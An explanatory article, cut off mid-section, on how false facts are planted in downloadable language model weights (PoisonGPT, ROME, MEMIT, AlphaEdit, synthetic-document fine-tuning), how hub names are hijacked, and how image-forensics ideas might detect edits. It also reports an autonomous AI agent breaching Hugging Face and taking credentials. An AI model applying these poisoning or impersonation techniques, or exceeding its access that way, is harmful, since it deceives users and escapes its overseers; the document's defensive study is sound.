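# Detecting false facts planted in downloadable AI models, with lessons from image forensics

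## Altered model files as a supply-chain threat

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose maker publishes its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it outputs. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine, train it further and upload the result for others to use. They can also change a few of the weights so that the model states a chosen falsehood, then share the file as if it were unaltered. Detecting such changes is a new problem, but image forensics specialists have worked on a similar one, detecting doctored photographs, for decades.

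The best-known example is PoisonGPT, which the company Mithril Security put online in July 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, the company's own account, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, a model with about six billion weights from the open research group EleutherAI, using a published method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Given a sentence pattern, a subject and a new ending, ROME computes a change to the weights that makes the model finish the sentence the new way. Here the subject was "first man who landed on the moon" and the new ending was Yuri Gagarin, who never went to the moon. In the demonstration, the edited model named Gagarin but answered another question correctly. Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, under the account name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from EleutherAI.

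Huynh and Hardouin also tested whether a routine quality check would detect the edit. They ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a standard set of test questions about toxic language, and measured a 0.1% difference in accuracy. A change to one fact about the moon landings would hardly affect a toxicity score, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that quality checks miss such edits. They gave no score for a test of general knowledge. But they are right that a hub screening uploads with ToxiGen would have accepted the edited model wherever it accepted the original.

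PoisonGPT was a demonstration by Mithril, which described its article about the model as "purely educational". The article also advertised AICert, a tool Mithril was building to prove which data and code had produced a model, and invited readers to join the waiting list. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the exercise both a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt". Hugging Face disabled the repository. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the site's policy, that Mithril's framing worked "as an advertisement for their company", and that existing procedures limited how far such a model could spread. But she conceded that current methods of examining models were "susceptible to missing critical aspects of model behavior".

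The fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood. Users downloaded the model a little over 40 times before it disappeared, and Huynh told Vice that most of them probably knew what they were getting. He also called the consequences minor, since the model was weak and differed from the original in a single fact. This does not contradict the article's earlier reference to misinformation "shaking entire democracies", which concerned a government or large organisation using the method at scale. The PoisonGPT exercise did not test that scenario.

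### From the maker to the user

A model's maker publishes a checkpoint, a file or set of files that holds the weights at one moment. Developers rarely handle these files themselves. Their code contains a name of the form author/model, and a software library downloads whatever the hub currently stores under that name.

Many of the models on a hub are modified versions of someone else's model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then applies further training, merging or quantization. The original published model is called the base model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantization stores each weight with less precision so that the model takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware. Some developers share only an adapter, a small set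 of extra weights applied on top of the base model.

Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month when *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) examined it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and traced family trees of fine-tuned, quantized, adapted and merged descendants. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. Cloud companies copy some of these models into their own catalogues, application builders take them from either place, and users may see only the application.

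An attacker can slip an altered file in at almost any of these steps. Perhaps the easiest way, which requires no impersonation, is to add an edit to a fine-tuned or quantized copy of a popular model and publish it under an invented name. Users expect the weights of such a copy to differ from the original's, so a difference alone doesn't make them suspicious.

Using a trusted name takes an attacker a little more work. Huynh and Hardouin played down the misspelling trick because it depends on a user's typing error and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real EleutherAI account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, Unit 42, showed that an attacker could sometimes take over a genuine name, because anyone could register the name of an organisation that had deleted its Hugging Face account.

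If a model's owner deletes their Hugging Face account without transferring the model, requests for it fail, which gives developers a chance to notice. The risk is harder to spot if the owner first transferred the model to a new account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and everything keeps working. Once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model's path, the redirect stops and the developer's unchanged code downloads the attacker's file.

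Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose authors' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each test, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a remote connection to their own servers. Both services deployed the model, giving the researchers access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that could be re-registered, and vulnerable entries in the catalogue of Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site. Google has since begun scanning daily for orphaned models. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to pin each download to one recorded version of the repository or keep a vetted copy in their own storage. Pinning protects against a later swap, but not against an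 edit already in the pinned version.

Deletions are common enough for this to matter. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) studied small applications hosted on Hugging Face, not models, and recorded 5,069 deletions in 30 days. It also found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted application that an attacker could replace by registering a conflicting name.

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, includes two further openings for attackers. In the first, a security researcher set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real companies (MITRE, 2026). Employees took the accounts for official ones, asked to join and uploaded their models, which gave the researcher full power to replace them. According to a copy of the case record, *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, the researcher also used EasyEdit, a free knowledge-editing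 tool, to show that the model Llama-2-7B could be given false facts, which makes the case similar to PoisonGPT. In the second, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write to them, and the open stores held over 1,000 distinct AI models.

A swap would do the most damage at the hub itself, the last point on the path, because the altered file would sit under the correct name in the correct account. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials. OpenAI traced the agent to one of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

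### What attackers have done so far

Criminals already use impersonation on model hubs. On 7 May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's description page copied OpenAI's almost word for word, but its instructions told users to run a script. The script printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the file's integrity. The function instead downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines.

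The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with roughly 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. A second account hosted six repositories with nearly the same script, several of them named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Users therefore get little protection from popularity figures and none from a familiar description page.

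The harm in that case came from a script, not the weights. Saraf and Balassiano also planted code. This matters for detection because hubs have tools that look for code. Hugging Face scans uploads with Picklescan, which searches a common model format for dangerous instructions. MITRE records two malicious models that got past it, but both contained something a scanner could find. A file with an implanted falsehood contains only the ordinary instructions, and the change is in some of its numbers.

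Has anyone used such a file against real users? The best public evidence is the maturity rating that MITRE gives each technique in its catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the levels: "Feasible" means that researchers have shown a technique to work in an academic setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 version of the catalogue, MITRE rates embedding malware in a model file as Realized. Poisoning a model's weights, an entry that explicitly includes changes to particular facts, stands at Demonstrated, and MITRE files PoisonGPT as an exercise. (Poisoning the data from which a model learns does have the Realized rating, but that happens before there is a finished file to tamper with.)

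There is no publicly documented case of anyone covertly altering a released model's weights to plant false facts. Such tampering is probably rare, since malware makes money immediately, while a planted fact in one copy among millions reaches few readers and earns nothing directly. But the lack of reported cases is only modest evidence that it is rare, because it would be hard to notice. Stolen passwords leave victims, and malware has to contact a server. By contrast, a model that is wrong about one date or one drug dose looks like it is making an ordinary mistake, and few people would think to investigate.

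### Weights, rank and singular values

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Information passes through the model as lists of numbers, and each matrix turns one list into another. A real model's matrices have thousands of rows and columns, but a two-by-two matrix is enough to show what an edit does.

To apply the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to a list, we multiply each row by the list entry by entry and add up the products in each row. The list (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), and (1, −1) stays (1, −1).

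One can split any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each of them a single column multiplied by a single row:

```
 2   1       1.5  1.5       0.5  -0.5
         =              +
 1   2       1.5  1.5      -0.5   0.5
```

In the first pattern all the rows are the same, and in the second each row is the other with its signs reversed. The rows of each pattern are therefore multiples of one another, so each pattern can be written as a column times a row. If the column and the row are both scaled to length one, a single number in front gives the strength of the pattern. The strengths here, 3 and 1, are the singular values of the matrix, listed by convention from largest to smallest. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, so this matrix has rank two.

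Now add a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and adding it is a rank-one edit:

```
 2   1        1  -1        3   0
         +             =
 1   2       -1   1        0   3
```

All four numbers have changed, yet the list (1, 1) still becomes (3, 3), while (1, −1) now becomes (3, −3), three times the previous result. An edit can therefore change the response to one input without affecting another. ROME uses algebra to choose the column and row so that the changed response belongs to one subject, such as the first man on the moon.

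In the example, the edited matrix has singular values 3 and 3, and an investigator can't tell from these values that they used to be 3 and 1. But subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives a difference with singular values 2 and 0, which means the change consists of a single pattern. A knowledge edit, a deliberate change to the weights that replaces one fact with another, can therefore be hard to detect from the edited file alone but obvious when that file is compared with the original.

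### What the attacker and the checker hold

Because the weights are public, the attacker can read and change all of them, run every public benchmark on the altered model before uploading it, and take as long as necessary. A more dangerous attacker, which security researchers call an adaptive attacker, also knows which detection method the checker uses and plans around it. Neither has the maker's secret signing key, and neither can control the maker's account without breaking into it or re-registering its name.

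The checker can read every weight and run the model, but does not know which fact to ask about or whether one was planted. Some tampering lies outside the weights. MITRE lists one such attack as Demonstrated. It alters the templates and built-in instructions that are stored in the same file as the weights and shape the model's input, so even a perfect examination of the weights would miss it.

A checker who has only the suspect file must rely on blind detection. This requires some expectation of what an unaltered model's weights or answers look like, and it works only if the edit violates that expectation.

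A checker who also has the base model, or a known fingerprint of it, can use reference comparison, as in the subtraction above. The hard parts are then finding the right original and telling a hostile change from the many legitimate ones that fine-tuning and quantization make. A model's parentage is usually given on the description page, in the repository or in an accompanying paper, and an attacker who uploads the file can write the first two. If the original is missing, the checker can't recreate it by repeating the training. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get the same weights twice, even with the full recipe, and that retraining would often be prohibitively expensive anyway.

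A model's maker can make alterations much easier to detect by adding a fragile watermark or a digital signature before release. A fragile watermark is a hidden mark designed to break when someone alters the file. A digital signature is a cryptographic value showing that the holder of a key approved exactly this file. Either one helps only a checker who knows to expect it and knows whose it should be. A careless user who mistook EleuterAI for EleutherAI could have verified a valid signature from EleuterAI.

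Recall and false-positive rate measure how well a detection method works. Recall is the share of tampered files it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of untampered files it flags by mistake. Huynh and Hardouin recognized that a hub would struggle to balance the two, since it wants untampered models to circulate freely.

Image forensics is the examination of photographs for evidence of where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. Examiners may have only the disputed picture, may also have the original or the camera that supposedly took it, or may be able to check a watermark or signature that the camera or publisher added at the start. A digital photograph, like a model checkpoint, is a table of numbers that anyone can copy and change without leaving a visible trace, so the same three situations arose first in image forensics.

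## How a false fact is written into a model's weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, the editing method used for PoisonGPT. They built it to test a theory of how language models recall facts. According to the theory, one part of the model works like a lookup table that takes the name of a subject and returns facts about it. If so, changing one entry in the table should change one fact.

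A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The block's first matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear function, produces a long list called the key, k. Its second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, and the block adds this value to the token's list.

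To find which of these parts matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL could complete. They scrambled the numbers representing the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored the original numbers one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the last token of the name at around layer 15 of 48 raised the probability to 15.0%. At that token, the feed-forward blocks contributed up to 6.6 percentage points and attention only 1.6.

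Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers supply facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's full name. The experiment shows that these blocks matter, but not that each fact is stored in only one of them. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. A checker therefore can't work out from the subject alone which matrix an attacker would have changed.

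### The rank-one edit

ROME first finds the subject's key, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value that makes the model produce the new ending while keeping the model's general description of the subject roughly the same. Subtracting the old value, Wk, from this new value gives a list of numbers called r.

The remaining step is to find a change to the matrix, ΔW, that maps k to r, so that the edited matrix gives the wanted value. Many matrices would do this, and ROME uses the one that least disturbs the model's response to ordinary keys, which Meng and colleagues sampled by running the model on Wikipedia text.

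Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, describe the choice as a balance between preserving old outputs and memorising a new one, which gives a short derivation. Put the ordinary keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K. The edit changes their outputs by ΔW K, so the aim is to make the sum of the squared entries of ΔW K as small as possible while keeping ΔW k = r. Let C = KKᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising under a condition, give

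```
ΔW C = a kᵀ        for some column a
ΔW   = a kᵀC⁻¹     multiplying by the inverse of C
r    = a (kᵀC⁻¹k)  because ΔW k must equal r

ΔW   = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)
```

For any input key, the edit changes the output by a multiple of the column r. The row kᵀC⁻¹ determines that multiple for each key. The multiple is large for keys that resemble k, but C⁻¹ reduces it in directions that ordinary keys often use. The denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that the output for k changes by exactly r. ΔW has rank one because it is one column times one row.

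To see the effect of C, suppose there are five ordinary keys, four equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1). C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every list unchanged. Let the subject's key be (1, 1) and the wanted value be (3, 1). The old value is (1, 1), so r = (2, 0).

```
kᵀC⁻¹            = (0.25, 1)
kᵀC⁻¹k           = 1.25
kᵀC⁻¹ / kᵀC⁻¹k   = (0.2, 0.8)

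       0.4  1.6                  1.4  1.6
ΔW =              W + ΔW  =
       0    0                    0    1
```

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required. It also shifts the common key (1, 0) by 0.4, to (1.4, 0), and the rare key (0, 1) by 1.6, to (1.6, 1), which is four times as far.

An edit that ignored C would have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Like ROME's edit, it would send the subject's key to (3, 1), but it would shift each of the five ordinary keys by 1. The squared shifts would total 5, compared with 3.2 for ROME. ROME's change is the larger matrix, though, with a singular value of 1.65 against 1.41. Protecting the common keys makes the edit harder to notice in the model's answers but makes the change to the stored weights slightly larger.

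In a real model, the keys have thousands of entries, so there is far more room to place a change where it affects few ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues measured the result on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as one that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They made 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the model later used for PoisonGPT. The false ending became more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true ending was more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer planted the facts just as reliably but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

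The falsehood also appeared in longer text. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in the same field as before. ROME's edits work in only one direction, however. A model edited to place a landmark in a new city will not necessarily name that landmark when asked what the city is known for. That question has a different subject, which produces a different key, so changing both answers takes two edits.

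### Planting many facts

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. The keys of all the new facts become the columns of a matrix K₁, the gaps between wanted and old values become the columns of R, and the change is

```
ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹
```

ROME requires the subject's key to map exactly to the new value. MEMIT allows some error on the new facts so that it disturbs the old ones less. With only one new fact and the numbers from the example above, the MEMIT formula gives a first row of (0.22, 0.89), which has the same proportions as ROME's but is smaller. The subject's key then maps to about (2.1, 1), a little over halfway to the target. In practice, the designers choose how heavily C counts, and the compromise makes edits only slightly less effective. When Gupta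 and colleagues made single edits to one layer of GPT-J, both methods succeeded every time on the original prompt, and they scored 97.3% (ROME) and 97.1% (MEMIT) on reworded prompts. They used a version of ROME called r-ROME because edits with the original could make the whole model collapse.

MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J it changes W in six consecutive layers, each supplying roughly an equal part of the new value. With 10,000 facts inserted at once, GPT-J gave the new answer as its first choice 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely moved, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row produced 21.0% and 0.9%, which amounts to a ruined model. (The inserted facts in this test were true ones, but the algebra is the same for falsehoods.)

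Even MEMIT damages a model when applied repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's answers about neighbouring facts steadily got worse as it received up to 2,000 MEMIT edits one by one. The same happened with ROME, although MEMIT overwrote just over a third as many of its own earlier edits as ROME did.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this damage in *AlphaEdit* by restricting the directions in which the weights can change. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for directions in which those keys have almost no component. AlphaEdit removes the part of an update that lies outside those directions. In the two-number example, suppose that all the ordinary keys were (1, 0). AlphaEdit could then change only the second column of W. If we ignore a term that keeps the update small, ΔW would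 have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). The edited W would send (1, 1) to (3, 1), and its output for (1, 0) would not change.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights. The figures are percentages.

| Method | False answer ahead of true one | Same, prompt reworded | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
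| MEND | 63.2 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that outputs nonsense will score around 50% in every column. MEND, ROME and MEMIT scored close to that. AlphaEdit did much better, but the model still lost more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts it had previously got right. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and even for those it is approximate, because real keys use almost every direction a little and the method treats small amounts as zero.

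Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success on the planted facts had fallen to between 48% and 50% in all four models they tested. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, a recovery they could not explain. Among newer designs, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success, but Phi-3 and Gemma-2 stayed below 50%. They suspect that these last two models arrange or rescale their feed-forward blocks in ways that break the method's assumptions. So an attacker can't count on a published editor working on every model. The limit on the number of edits matters much less, since PoisonGPT needed only one.

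MEND, the earliest of the four, uses small trained networks to propose the edit instead of calculating it from a formula (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, 2021). The networks start from the gradient, the set of weight changes that would most quickly make the wanted answer more probable. Applied directly, the gradient tends to overfit, so the model learns one wording of the fact and gets others wrong. The networks learn to adjust the gradient by training on many practice edits. They are scored on whether the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

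This is feasible because, for each token, the gradient of one matrix is a single column times a single row, so the networks can work on two lists of numbers instead of millions of separate weights. On GPT-J, MEND succeeded in 88% of edits in a text-completion test, against 80% for plain fine-tuning. But in the CounterFact comparison by Meng and colleagues, its success rate on reworded prompts was only 53.6%. Its success rate also drops when many edits are made at once, falling from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 on a small question-answering model. *PropMEND* (2025) describes a later version that changes the training goals so that an edited fact carries over into related answers.

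### Training on false documents

The other way to plant a falsehood is to train the model on text that presents it as true. Safety researchers developed this technique, called synthetic-document fine-tuning, to control what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the false claim holds, including background and consequences. A language model then writes many documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The target model trains on these documents by predicting the next token, just as it originally learned from web pages.

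In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues planted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This method takes far more text than a knowledge edit, which needs only a sentence or two about the fact. But the documents cost little when a model writes them, and the trainer doesn't need to know where in the network the fact is stored.

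In this procedure, each document slightly adjusts the weights to make its next words more probable, and the adjustments accumulate across all the layers being trained, without singling out a matrix or a key. Slocum and colleagues trained an adapter with LoRA, a common method that learns a low-rank change for each chosen matrix. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction and can change every weight in the model. In both cases, the result looks like that of any other fine-tuning.

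### Number of matrices, rank and reach

| Method | Matrices changed | Rank of the change in each matrix | How far the falsehood carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One | One | Rewordings about the same subject, but not the reverse statement |
| MEMIT | Several (six in GPT-J) | Number of facts | Rewordings |
| AlphaEdit | Several | Number of facts | Rewordings, but seldom indirect consequences |
| MEND | Six in GPT-style models | At most the number of tokens in the edit examples | About half of rewordings on GPT-J |
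| Synthetic documents | Many, possibly all | Set by the adapter, or unrestricted | Practical tasks and estimates several steps removed |

In GPT-J, the matrix W has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, about 67 million weights or 1.1% of the model. ROME's rank-one edit can change all of them, but the whole change is the product of one column and one row, which together contain only 20,480 numbers. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, proved that for the ROME family, the rank of the change normally equals the number of facts edited together. Someone with both the original and edited files can therefore count the facts, unless there are more facts than rows, because a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows.

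The size of the change is harder to compare, since few studies report it in a common unit. MEMIT divides the new value among several layers, so each matrix needs a smaller change than if only one layer were edited. The size also depends on the model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL is strong enough to almost coincide with the largest single pattern in the edited matrix, while in Llama 3 the resemblance is weak. Results from the older models used in most editing papers may therefore make edits look more conspicuous than they would be in current models.

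Slocum and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much each kind of false fact affects a model's answers on related tasks. They planted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to an inverse-cube law of gravity, and compared AlphaEdit, synthetic documents and a persuasive instruction in the prompt. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers tested this indirectly by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

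Models trained on synthetic documents used the false fact in all three kinds of task, except when it was wildly implausible. Even the gravity claim sometimes affected answers on distant topics, such as one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting worked about as well across the tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed because the edited model often adopted one part of the story and contradicted the rest.

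The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed to replace one short answer with another. Slocum and colleagues had to break each multi-paragraph story into single-sentence edits to use it. Still, the result is consistent with ROME's failure on reversed statements. Both methods attach new information to the key for a particular name, and a question that never mentions the name may not produce that key. Synthetic documents describe the consequences of the claim as well as the claim itself. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason the claim spread so widely. Training on paraphrases of the same story worked less well.

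An attacker could instead alter the prompt instructions and templates stored beside the weights. A falsehood placed there can influence many answers, but it is less durable than one in the weights. The models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* were specially trained to accept whatever facts their prompt contained, yet they were still easier to argue out of a falsehood than models that had it in their weights.

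### Evidence of harm

Meng and colleagues warned in the 2022 ROME paper that others could use direct editing to add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data" to a model. Han and colleagues ran an early test in medicine, reported in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024). They changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical statements and checked the method on 1,025 of them. The false information appeared in the model's answers, but the model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. One feed-forward matrix in GPT-J makes up the same share of the weights, so the 1.1% measures how much of the file the edit touched, not how much medical knowledge it damaged.

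That combination makes a planted medical fact dangerous. A hospital evaluating the model would probably test it on a standard set of medical questions, and the edited model would pass unless a question happened to cover an altered fact.

One edit can also affect more than a single fact. Youssef and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Chen and colleagues found that a single malicious edit biased a model, and Hazra and colleagues found that a single edit led a model to give unethical responses. The oven test by Slocum and colleagues points to a different risk, since the falsehood ended up in code. A user who would question a strange baking temperature in a chat might never see it inside a program.

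Large numbers of edits can also damage a model's overall performance. Suresh and Hariharan gave Llama 3 8B up to 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, testing it along the way. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, was stable until around 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Ordinary benchmarks would reveal this damage, but an attacker who wants to plant one falsehood has no reason to make thousands of edits.

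These studies measured only the models' output, not whether patients, programmers or other users acted on a planted falsehood. They show that edited models give harmful answers, but not how often those answers would hurt anyone.

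## Traces left by rounding and number formats

An attacker who has changed a model's weights must save them, and saving usually rounds them. JPEG, the most common image compression format, also rounds a picture's numbers each time someone saves it, and by the early 2000s image examiners had learned to recognise pictures that had been saved this way twice.

### Double JPEG compression

JPEG software divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to turn each block into 64 numbers, called DCT coefficients. Each coefficient measures the strength of one pattern of light and dark in the block. The software then divides each coefficient by a whole number, called the quantization step, and rounds the result. With a step of 7, a coefficient of 24 becomes 3, and a program that opens the picture multiplies 3 by 7 to get 21. Larger steps make smaller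 files but lose more detail. The file includes a table of its steps because programs need them to display the picture.

Suppose a camera saves a picture using a step of 7 for some coefficient. Someone then opens the picture in an editor and saves it again with a step of 5. The reopened coefficient is a multiple of 7, so dividing it by 5 amounts to multiplying the whole number in the first file by 7/5, or 1.4. The editor rounds the answer:

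```
Number in the first file     0   1    2    3    4    5   6    7
Multiplied by 1.4            0   1.4  2.8  4.2  5.6  7   8.4  9.8
Number in the second file    0   1    3    4    6    7   8    10
```

No whole number ends up as 2, 5 or 9. A histogram, which counts how many coefficients have each value, would normally have a tall bar at zero and fall away smoothly on both sides. Here it has gaps at 2 and 5, and the pattern repeats every seven values. If the steps were swapped, with 5 in the camera and 7 in the editor, some bars would be too tall instead. The multiplier would be 5/7, so 1 and 2 would both become 1, and 5 and 6 would both become 4, while the bars at 2 and 3 would receive only one number each. *Statistical Tools for Digital Forensics* (Popescu and Farid, 2004) described these repeating gaps and peaks. In real pictures the gaps are not always empty, because opening a picture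 also rounds its pixels.

An examiner can infer the camera's step from the gaps, because the file records the editor's step, 5. Gaps at 2, 5 and 9 match a camera step of 7. A step of 6 would have left gaps at 3 and 9, and a step of 8 would have left them at 1, 4, 7 and 9. Lukáš and Fridrich (2003), in *Estimation of primary quantization matrix in double compressed JPEG images*, tried three ways to do this and had the most success with a neural network.

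Battiato, Giudice and colleagues (2020), in *In-Depth DCT Coefficient Distribution Analysis for First Quantization Estimation*, used a library of examples instead. They cropped a small patch from each of 8,157 uncompressed photographs and compressed every patch twice, with all combinations of steps from 1 to 22, producing nearly four million double-compressed patches. For a new picture, their program finds the patches with the most similar histograms and takes the original step from those.

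The program got 85% of the steps right when the quality setting rose from 70 to 90 between the two saves, on a scale where higher quality means smaller steps. When both saves used quality 90, it got only 24% right. Two equal steps give a multiplier of one, which leaves every number unchanged. The program also did badly when the second save was coarser, getting 30% right when quality fell from 95 to 80.

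Double compression alone does not prove tampering. Battiato and colleagues note that an ordinary photograph goes through it when a phone saves the picture and a social network compresses it again. Examiners therefore look for parts of a picture that differ from the rest. Suppose a forger pastes a person into a photograph and saves it. The person's old grid of blocks has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the new one, according to *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021). If the grids don't line up, the new blocks cut across the old ones and the regular gaps do not form, so the background looks double-compressed but the person does not.

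*Dual JPEG Compatibility* (Levecque, Butora and Bas, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether the supposed compression could have produced a block. In the simplified example above, a single 2 would prove tampering, because no whole number multiplied by 1.4 rounds to 2. For a real block, the program searches for an earlier block that would have produced it. If it tries every candidate and none works, someone altered the block. An examiner who knows the exact compression software and settings will never flag an unaltered block this way. But the test also fails on resaved pictures when the second save is coarser than the first, and Levecque and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

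### Low bits in model weights

A computer stores a weight much like a number in scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The standard 32-bit format has 23 bits for the fraction. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in released models, has the same sign and exponent bits but only seven bits for the fraction. It can represent 128 values between 1 and 2, spaced 1/128 apart, and another 128 between 2 and 4, spaced 1/64 apart.

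Programs often convert bfloat16 weights to 32 bits before calculating with them, which adds sixteen zero bits to the end of each number. Suppose someone then multiplies a weight of 1.5 by 1.4. The answer, 2.1, falls between the neighboring bfloat16 values 2.09375 and 2.109375. The 32-bit format uses its sixteen low bits to store a number much closer to 2.1, so the changed weight no longer ends in sixteen zeros, while the untouched weights around it still do. A checker can find such a weight without the original model. However, saving the file in bfloat16 rounds 2.1 to 2.09375 and removes the trace.

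### Repairing damaged models without the original

*Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026) tested how much a search for damaged weights depends on these low bits. It used two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. SmolVLM-256M answered questions about a circle's position relative to a square, and LFM2-VL-450M answered yes-or-no questions about the positions of objects in photographs.

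Aluguvelly damaged each model in three places, multiplying a quarter of the rows in one matrix by constants, adding random noise to 1% of the weights in another, and reversing the signs of some rows in a third. The calculations used 32-bit arithmetic, so the multiplication and the noise filled the low bits of the weights they changed. The sign reversals changed only the sign bit.

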